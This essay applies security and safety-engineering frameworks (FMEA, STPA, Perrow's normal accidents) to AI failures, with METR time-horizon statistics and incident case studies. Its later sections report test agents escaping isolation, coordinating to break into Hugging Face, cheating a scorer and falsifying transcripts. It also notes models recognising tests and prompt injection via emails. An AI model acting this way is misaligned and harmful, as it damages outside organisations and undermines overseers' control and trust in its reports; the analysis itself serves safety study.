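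According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence about how it will behave in use. The same month, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

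### The security mindset

Schneier uses the term *security mindset* for the habit of asking how someone could make something go wrong on purpose. One of his examples, which Yudkowsky quotes, is a toy ant farm that came with a card to post to the manufacturer to get the ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card.

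Yudkowsky divides this habit into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block each one. The harder one is to remove the assumptions that an attack could exploit. A programmer with ordinary paranoia might protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the same computer. Hiding seven keys would add little protection, because someone who can find the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. This is another example of common-cause failure. A better solution is to store only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled form that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The computer can still check a password by scrambling what the user types and comparing the results, but the file no longer contains the passwords themselves.

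Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a hypothetical AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Suppose such a system could improve itself overnight, and would be dangerous if it improved too far before anyone checked it. He argues that its developers should not rely on a guess that such fast progress is unlikely. They could make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more, so that its safety would not depend on the speed. Similarly, the system should use only methods that its operators have approved, instead of any method they have not yet forbidden. His general rule is that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, however confident they are that it will fail.

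When the sceptic in the dialogue asks for a more reasonable standard, the security expert replies, "You think you're negotiating with me, but you're really negotiating with Murphy's Law." In Anderson and Needham's terms, her example is Satan's computer rather than Murphy's, since it is a light bulb that hackers have taken over. But the problems of chance failure and deliberate attack overlap. Yudkowsky points to OpenBSD, an operating system that has become very robust because its developers treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole. Anderson and Needham's main rule for protocols was to state every name and assumption explicitly. The same rule might have prevented the failure of Edward Murphy's gauges, if his drawings did leave their orientation unspecified.

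Many people think this standard is too strict. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, points out that large companies knowingly accept some fraud because it is a tiny fraction of their costs. The computer scientist James Mickens, whom Schneier quotes in *Mickens on Security*, mocks researchers who imagine enemies with fantastic powers. He writes that in practice "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", and that a good password and some care with email are probably enough against anyone except an intelligence service. Anderson and Needham's own evidence partly supports him, since most real security failures in surveys of banking systems and utility meters came from people exploiting ordinary blunders in design and management.

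These objections are convincing where losses are small and recoverable, as when a bank loses 0.1% of its revenue to fraud and can adjust its defences the next year. The objections are much weaker where a single failure could be irreversible, or where the system searching for flaws is as capable as an intelligence service. Yudkowsky's follow-up limits the argument similarly, as he considers the security mindset most important for very new kinds of system under heavy optimisation pressure.

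His claims about who has this skill are harder to accept. He writes that people without it always fail to secure a complex system, but he offers no data and admits he does not know how to teach the skill. Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill may be two ends of one scale, though the password example is good advice either way.

A more serious difficulty with the comparison to computer security is that AI developers partly decide what their systems select for, whereas a lockmaker has no influence over what burglars want. If developers could specify exactly what they wanted, a more powerful search would give them more of it. This is not enough reassurance, because in the example of the 1,000 versions of a program, a flaw in the test could decide which version won without any of them being hostile. But that example assumed that the flaw gave a large advantage and that the search was wide enough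 to find it. The comparison with computer security cannot show whether a particular AI system meets those conditions, because that depends on its training and its tests.

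## Failure modes of learned systems

An analyst filling in an FMEA table for a pump can look up the usual ways that pumps fail. The table is much harder to fill in for a *learned system*, such as an image classifier or a language model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers have listed ways that learned systems fail, and a few have tried to predict how often these failures occur.

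### What changes with a learned part

A part fails when it stops meeting its requirements, so someone must first have stated them. Developers of learned systems usually state them only partly, through examples or a score. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, discuss programs that learn by trial and error to maximize a score. Such a program may reach an impossibly high score by exploiting a flaw in its environment, while doing exactly what its designers specified. In one incident they include, the computer-controlled side in a video game used a bug to overpower human players. Whether that was a failure depends on a requirement that nobody had written down. Instructions in ordinary language have the same weakness, and Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect accidents from instructions that are badly specified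 or misinterpreted.

FMEA also assumes that an analyst can divide a system into parts with known failure modes. Some image classifiers mislabel a picture after a change to a single pixel. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research that traces such errors to patterns that help identify objects but are invisible to people. Training a classifier to ignore these patterns makes it harder to fool, but also less accurate. An engineer has no defective component to replace, because the same patterns produce both right and wrong answers.

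Murphy's strain gauges drew a flat line that the crew could see, but many wrong answers from learned systems look like right ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of language models that passed evidence along and ended with a forecast. In one case, the later models did not check whether the earlier ones had found anything of substance, and the chain still produced a confident probability.

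Engineers who replace a valve with another of the same type can keep most of their table of failure rates, but a new version of a language model may behave differently on every task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus on a few public tasks. Success rose from 0% to 100% on one task and from 0% to 83% on another, and stayed at 0% on a third. Failure rates measured on the old version would have been wrong for the new one on the first two tasks. The comparison left out tasks on which the old version always succeeded, so it could not show whether the new one had begun to fail at any of them.

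### Lists of failure modes

Early lists mostly sorted incidents after they happened. One scheme that Williams and Yampolskiy describe records the source of the problem, the kind and scale of harm, and whether anyone acted negligently or maliciously. They also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight. Sorting past incidents helps analysts decide which causes deserve attention, but not which failures to list in a table for a new system.

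For groups of language-model agents, much of the work from 2026 builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It organises 1,642 *traces*, or records of what the agents did on a task, into 14 failure modes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The traces come from seven frameworks, which are software packages for making agents work together. The modes fall into three categories:

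| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | an agent departs from its task or role, or nothing tells it when to stop | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | an agent restarts the conversation, drifts off the task or ignores another agent | 36.94% |
| Task verification | nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | 21.30% |

The shares are only a rough guide. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports them from just over 200 traces, and *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages changed in a later revision. A language model labelled the larger set of traces, and it may have missed some of the same failures that the agents missed.

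The frequency of a failure mode is also a poor measure of the damage it does. An agent that repeats a step may only waste time, while one that approves a wrong result can ruin the job. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) therefore examines which MAST modes distinguish failed runs from successful ones. *β* plays the same role in the military criticality number.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because even a group of capable people can fail if it is badly organised. This is plausible, but a list of failures cannot establish it. Testing it would require putting stronger models into the same frameworks and seeing which failures remained. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the conclusion in support of its own remedy, which is to have several agents do each step and take the consensus. Like other forms of redundancy, this works only to the extent that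 the agents make different mistakes.

Newer cases do not always fit the list. In the forecasting study, one group of agents criticised one another until a correct minority view disappeared, which MAST covers as a breakdown in communication. Another group settled on a midpoint between its members' views, which matched no single mode. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate list for agents that work for different people and keep their own private records. In the systems behind MAST, the agents shared a coordinator and a workspace. Three MAST modes, including the loss of a conversation's history, depend on that sharing and have no counterpart in the new list. The new list also includes a failure that MAST lacks, in which a useful agent is never discovered by the others.

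*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes shorter lists from industry, with four, five, six and eleven failure modes. Some entries, such as endless loops and timeouts, could apply to almost any program, while others, such as "hallucinated completion", are more specific to language models. The lists probably differ so much because a language model has no parts that correspond to valves or bearings, so each author has to decide where one failure mode ends and the next begins.

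Even an incomplete list of failure modes can lead to useful safeguards. *Maat* matches MAST modes to fixed checks at the points where one agent hands work to another, such as checking that every required field is present. This check would catch an agent that left out a delivery date, but probably not one that made up a believable date.

### FMEA and STPA on a learned part

Under the 1980 military standard, analysts check each part of a system for six kinds of failure. If a shop connects a language model to its payment system to read complaints and issue refunds, nearly all the model's possible failures are of one kind, in which the part keeps running but does its job badly. The model might refund a customer who has no claim, refuse one who does, follow an instruction hidden in an email, or report a refund it never made. An analyst can think of these failures but has no diagram of parts for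 checking whether the list is complete.

The columns for effects and detection are still useful. If nobody would notice a wrongful refund of $10,000 before the annual audit, the shop can add a few lines of ordinary code that reject any refund above $100, regardless of why the model went wrong.

Criticality numbers are much less useful, because they depend on a stable failure rate and a stable share for each failure mode. Suppose the current version of a shop's email system makes 20 mistakes in 10,000 emails, all of them small refunds to people with weak claims. The next version makes only ten, all from obeying instructions hidden in the emails. The failure rate has halved, but the shop is worse off if thieves find out and send thousands of such emails.

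STPA avoids part of this problem because it starts from commands instead of broken parts. The analyst asks when the command "issue a refund" would be unsafe, such as when the customer has already received the money, and then checks whether the model gets any feedback about earlier payments. Without that feedback, the model may pay twice. The analyst can discover this without knowing how the model works inside. STPA can also cover loops that run through the outside world. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that a system's predictions can change the data that reaches it later. In the shop, customers might learn which phrases win refunds and copy them.

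The missing specification is still a problem for STPA. To say when a refund is unsafe, the analyst has to write down the shop's policy, including the exceptions that experienced staff decide case by case. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a shop that wants to know how often the model will fail has to measure the failure rate.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR's 50% time horizon, measured in human working time, is the best-known measurement of this kind for agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of time horizons at other success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, however far it has got. Statisticians call this chance the *hazard rate*, but "hazard" has a different meaning in safety engineering.

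With a constant hazard rate, success falls with task length as radioactivity falls with time. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−*t*/*T*).

If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, doubling the length of a task it has a 50% chance of finishing lowers that chance to 25%. Its chance of success should be 80% on tasks of length *T* × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32*T*, where *T* is the task length at which the chance is 50%. Ord thought the rate would be constant if a long task is a chain of small steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole, which would also mean that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

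The measured ratios are lower than this:

| Model and set of tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original tasks | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer tasks | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

Ord considered the first measured ratio close enough, given the noise. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a METR statement reproduced in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. If Ord's model were right, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half. The gap remained even after METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours.

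### Why the gap is so wide

Part of the gap comes from how METR fits its curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made every curve too flat. The flatness had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons. The Opus 4.5 figures on the original tasks predate the correction. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the original data without this mistake, using only tasks with at least two runs. The new fit puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 2 hours 12 minutes, and its slope implies a ratio of about 0.25. On the newer tasks, Zhao's slopes imply ratios from 0.10 to 0.25 for ten leading models. The ratio of 0.09 was therefore unusually low, but all ten are still below Ord's prediction.

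Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds. A failure with a predicted chance of 1 in 1,000 counts about ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure with a predicted chance of 1 in 2. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result got worse. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose to at least 0.22.

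The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. A rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17, though METR puts little weight on the exact numbers. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncorrected 50% horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

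Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and this alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose 40% of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for a certain agent and 60% have a half-life of 18 hours. Each task has a constant hazard rate, exactly as Ord assumed. But over all the tasks together, success falls to 80% at 28 minutes and to 50% only at 4 hours 46 minutes, almost the same as METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks pull success below 80% early, and the easy ones keep it above 50% for hours. (I chose the numbers to match, so they show only that such a mixture is possible.)

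A model's chance of success can vary widely even among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, it would succeed twice in a row on about 42% of all these tasks, compared with 25% if every task had an even chance. It would succeed at least once in two attempts on about 58% of the tasks, rather than 75%, so retrying would help less than it would if every task had an even chance.

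The tasks' subject matter probably explains some of the variation. A commenter on the post about Opus 4.5 noted that the model solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. Most of the shorter tasks were in cybersecurity. The numbers are small, however. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours.

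For short tasks, length is a particularly poor guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A small change in an agent's success rate can therefore move an 80% horizon in this range by many minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of the range.

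### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Other researchers have questioned the constant rate itself. Hamilton (2026) thought it implausible because longer tasks also tend to be harder, and fitted a *Weibull curve*, in which the chance of success is

e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*).

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and stopped assuming a constant rate. If *k* is 0.6, a typical value for the models, the predicted ratio of the two horizons is 0.15.

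*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating, instead of modelling the task as a chain of steps. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of *T* completes a task of length *t* with probability *T*/(*T* + *t*). The ratio of the agent's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is then 0.25, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not Opus 4.6.

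Zhao argues that none of these curves can show how the risk changes within a task. In the example with two kinds of task, each task's failure rate is constant, but the overall rate falls with length because most of the hard tasks fail early. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that if METR's type of curve is right and the ratio is 0.25 or lower, the same curve could come from hazard rates that are constant or rising within each task. If the ratio is below 0.25, the hazard rates could also be falling.

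Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the hazard rate changes. If a task of length *t* has a constant hazard rate *λ*, one run succeeds with probability e^(−*λt*) and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2*λt*), the same as one run on a task twice as long. This equality still holds when averaged over tasks with different hazard rates, provided that the mix of rates is the same at every length. An analyst can therefore find the length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs both succeed at length *t*. If that length is less than 2*t*, the hazard rate cannot be constant or falling throughout.

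Zhao's estimate for Opus 4.5 on the newer tasks corresponds to tasks only 1.3 times as long, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 1.5. The intervals for nine of the ten leading models were entirely below 2, which suggests that the risk rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten intervals was entirely below 2. Difficulty for an agent may also grow faster than the time a person needs. The paper is a preprint by one author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code and reports having personally checked the results. It gives good reason to doubt that the risk falls during a task, but only weak evidence that it rises. Researchers could settle the question by running the same task at several lengths.

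The choice of statistical model matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For Opus 4.6, a constant hazard rate would put the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes, while METR's curve puts it at about 20 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve predicts a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve, and that the data cannot show which is right. METR typically runs each task eight times, but by the 3/*n* rule it would take about 300 successes in a row to support a claim of 99% reliability on a single task.

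## Whether accidents with AI systems are normal accidents

Time horizons describe what a model can do when it works on a task by itself. Companies also connect models to other software, to staff and to one another, and these connections can cause accidents. If these are normal accidents in Perrow's sense, more reliable models will not be enough to prevent them, but better management could prevent many of them if they happen because managers ignore warnings.

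### Why Perrow's theory might apply

Williams and Yampolskiy argue that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, which leads to more normal accidents. They see an early example in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings to suit the machine they controlled. Such a controller could run smoothly for a long time, suddenly make the machine swing back and forth, and then settle down again. While the machine ran steadily, its behaviour varied too little to keep the controller's estimates accurate, so they drifted until the swings began. The swings provided enough variation to correct the estimates, and the controller recovered. An operator who inspected it afterwards might have found nothing broken. A simple thermostat can't fail this way because it makes no estimates.

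Several features of AI systems bear on Perrow's two dimensions:

| Feature | Example | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| opaque parts | operators see a model's answer but not how it arose | interactive complexity |
| competing aims | bots on Wikipedia kept making edits that conflicted with one another's | interactive complexity |
| speed | automated share trading can go wrong before anyone notices | tight coupling |
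| reliance on automation | a driver who is out of practice suddenly has to take over from the car | tight coupling, because there is no good substitute |
| pressure to release | a company shortens its tests to keep up with a rival | neither directly, but it can make both worse |

The first four come from Williams and Yampolskiy, while Kroll and colleagues emphasise the pressure to release products. That pressure doesn't fit well on Perrow's chart because it describes the company rather than the technology, though a rushed company will probably leave less slack and understand its system less well.

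Williams and Yampolskiy rate the coupling and complexity around an AI component and look up the risk of a system accident in a table. They also ask how soon the AI's output takes effect, how visible a problem would be, how often anyone checks, and how easily someone could correct it. These ratings are rough, since a process that baffles a new operator may be routine for an experienced one. The ratings are also limited by what the analyst can imagine. For example, Williams and Yampolskiy estimate that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, but they later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free the person.

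### Three faults behind one set of complaints

Perrow's definitions suggest four questions about a real event. Did several failures interact? Was the interaction unforeseen? Could the people in charge understand it at the time? Did they have time to stop it?

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults that overlapped in time:

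- From 5 August, some short requests to one version of Claude went to servers meant for very long ones.
- On 25 August, a wrong setting made some answers to English questions include stray Thai or Chinese characters, and put obvious errors in some code.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

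A fault initially misrouted 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers. This made the fault more common, and two days later it misrouted 16% of requests in the worst hour.

The compiler fault is an even better example of an unforeseen interaction. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and its engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. That fault then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

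Anthropic could not make sense of this for weeks. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If such errors were independent and affected 0.8% of messages, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one. In practice the errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than others, which made the complaints harder to interpret.

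But engineers had plenty of time to undo the faulty changes, and could do so without endangering anyone. They began on 2 September. In Perrow's terms, this was an incident in a complex but loosely coupled system, more like his example of universities than his example of nuclear plants. It supports the claim that AI systems have interactions nobody foresees, but not the claim that problems spread too fast to stop.

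### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second case did far more harm to outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone without internet access, but agents found a way to message each other, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

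Several failures interacted. In its technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": some tasks were impossible, the agents kept trying anyway, and messages from other agents drew them away from their original goals. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

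OpenAI had provided the agents with a shared service that supplied software packages, partly so that they would not need to contact outside suppliers directly. The agents met through this service and also got out through it. Perrow described the same kind of hidden connection on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, and the case also supports his warning that safety measures can create new routes to an accident.

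It is much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| late May | an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | responders traced a security alert to agents using the message board | on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
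| 4–5 July | heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service | engineers repaired it and tightened access, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | another alert, six days after the break-in had ended | staff stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

Perrow's defenders could reply that the separate pieces were familiar but their combination was not. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation, and the scale of their cooperation does seem to have been a surprise. But nobody had to predict an attack by 700 agents to decide in June that agents escaping their limits should stop. The warning was also closer to the final event than the Davis-Besse warning was to Three Mile Island, since it came from the same company and shared service two weeks earlier.

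The people in charge could probably have understood what was happening. The agents wrote out their reasoning in words, and OpenAI already had monitors that could check such reasoning but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Even so, OpenAI had monitors it could have used, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the core.

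There was also time to stop the test, but not for people to check each step once the attack was under way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds on average. But OpenAI could have safely ended the whole test at any point because an agent, unlike a reactor's core, is harmless once it has been shut down. A fast system is not necessarily tightly coupled if the operator can stop it safely.

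Most of the evidence about missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response. But companies rarely invent embarrassing mistakes, so this part of OpenAI's account is fairly credible. Perrow did not count Challenger as a system accident because people had made large, avoidable mistakes, and he would probably have excluded the Hugging Face break-in for the same reason.

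Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If one wrong setting was enough to turn an exercise into a real attack, these were closer to component failure accidents than to normal accidents, because a wrong setting is a familiar mistake that someone can check for before a test begins. The gap between April and July also suggests that the difficulty was noticing the breaches rather than reacting to them within minutes. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

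### Hazards that people already knew about

Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons, and that AI companies are repeating the pattern. They reject the idea that these disasters came from interactions nobody could have foreseen. At Silicon Valley Bank, one of their examples, risk staff ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

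Kroll and colleagues find similar habits in AI development. Companies treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety, safety reviewers often cannot block a release, and companies pass inconvenient findings to lawyers and publicists. Blame also tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. When an Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term *moral crumple zone* for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

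Kroll and colleagues cite Perrow with approval on accidents in which every component works as expected. They disagree with him mainly about whether such accidents come as a surprise.

The Hugging Face break-in fits Kroll and colleagues' account well, since staff knew about the message board but this did not lead to a decision to stop. Anthropic's faults in 2025 fit it less well. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests, but there is no sign that anyone had identified the compiler fault and decided to ignore it. One of Kroll and colleagues' own AI examples also fits less well. A program for finding patients who needed extra care used past medical costs as a measure of illness. Black patients in the United States had lower costs for equally serious conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not realise that using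 costs would introduce it, so they were not ignoring a known hazard, although someone with different experience might have spotted it.

Hindsight also makes it harder to judge the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June. They may have seen many alerts that came to nothing. If only one such alert in 500 leads to a serious breach, stopping every time would interrupt 500 tests to prevent one breach. That could still be worthwhile if a stop costs $10,000 and a breach costs more than $5 million. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts there were and what followed them. But this alert was unusually specific, because responders had already established that agents were communicating and moving through the network.

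### A part that looks for a way through

Perrow already counts people, who have goals, among a system's components. The captain of the *Torrey Canyon* wanted to catch the tide, and the operators at Three Mile Island wanted to protect the plant. But Perrow mostly describes people who misunderstand a system while trying to run it properly. His theory is much less useful when a component keeps looking for a way past the safeguards.

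Suppose a system has three barriers, each of which fails on one attempt in 1,000. If the barriers fail independently, a chance accident that requires all three to fail at once takes a billion attempts on average. An agent that gets past one barrier may be able to keep what it has gained while it works on the next, in which case it needs only about 3,000 attempts. OpenAI's agents could do this together because they posted their discoveries where others could use them. The usual argument that several unlikely failures will almost never coincide doesn't apply to a component that can collect them one at a time.

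A searching component can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These agents were trying to influence how someone would judge their work, whereas the indicator at Three Mile Island misled the operators because of its design. An analyst who assumes the records are merely incomplete would overlook the falsification.

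Most of the agents already had a correct answer to their task, which they had obtained by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained. Some agents that found the message board described the attack as unethical and refused to take part, which makes it harder still to list one failure mode for all of them.

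Leveson's model fits this case better than Perrow's because it treats accidents as problems of control. The agents gave commands based on a false process model, in which the scorer was stricter than it really was. But STPA starts from a diagram of who can control what, and OpenAI's diagram would presumably have shown no line from the agents to Hugging Face. To foresee the accident, an analyst would have had to consider that the agents might create that line.

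Williams and Yampolskiy also thought coupling and complexity were not enough. They rate an AI's goals and its ability to escape separately, on scales that run from ordinary software to a hypothetical system that hides its aims and can break through most security. For a system in the middle, they recommend treating the AI as a weak human adversary and using normal computer security. They wrote in 2021 that existing AI either did not try to escape or was unable to. That is no longer true, and treating the agents of July 2026 as weak adversaries would have underestimated them.

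Kroll and colleagues direct attention to the organisations that build and use AI, rather than treating AI as a source of disaster in itself. That focus is useful here because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. It leaves a different gap, however, because a review of management alone would not have revealed that agents could combine their discoveries, which also required studying what the agents did when they got stuck.

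### What to change

Perrow's theory suggests making systems simpler, with fewer connections. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend reducing the complexity around an AI component, adding central control there, and keeping a non-AI backup wherever the system cannot be switched off. They took these rules from older industries and illustrated them with case studies, including one on HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This makes the rules plausible but does not show that they reduce accidents.

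The real incidents offer a little more evidence for simplification. Anthropic replaced the approximate calculation affected by the compiler fault with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. OpenAI removed the shared package service from its research environment. Each change eliminates a known route to failure instead of adding another alarm, but neither protects against connections nobody has found.

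OpenAI has also tried to respond faster. When the most severe alerts arrive, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the average pace of the July attack, agents would take about 150 actions in that time. Thirty minutes is much better than two weeks, but it could still be too slow if a few actions are enough to cause serious damage. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. False alarms would then interrupt more tests, which is acceptable because pausing a test harms nobody.

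It may help even more to test agents with the same protections that customers get. OpenAI reports that its public product's instructions and surrounding software can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test. OpenAI measured this itself, using a test it designed after the incident. It had left out some protections to measure the models' full abilities, so restoring them could also make a dangerous ability harder to detect.

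Kroll and colleagues put more weight on who has the power to stop work. They recommend appointing critics, but warn that a critic without independence or influence only creates the appearance of scrutiny. In experiments, people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when their colleagues regarded the role as an exercise. It is better for managers to decide in advance what will make them stop work.

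Large internet companies do this with an *error budget*, the amount of failure allowed in a service before its engineers delay new features. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Managers can usually overrule the limit, but companies deliberately make this difficult. Kroll and colleagues point out that these services are highly reliable even though they change constantly. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Customers notice an outage immediately and the company loses money, whereas a risky experiment may cost the company nothing until it goes wrong. For this reason, Kroll and colleagues think outside pressure, including regulation, is sometimes necessary.

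Incident reports could help outsiders apply that pressure. METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR described 44 such cases in May 2026, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The break-in at Hugging Face happened about two months later, so collecting reports is not enough, and someone who can stop a test also has to use them.

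The July investigation shows why independence matters and how limited it can be. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, returning partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected how it drafted and redacted the report. An official investigator with a legal right to the records would not have to worry about being invited back.

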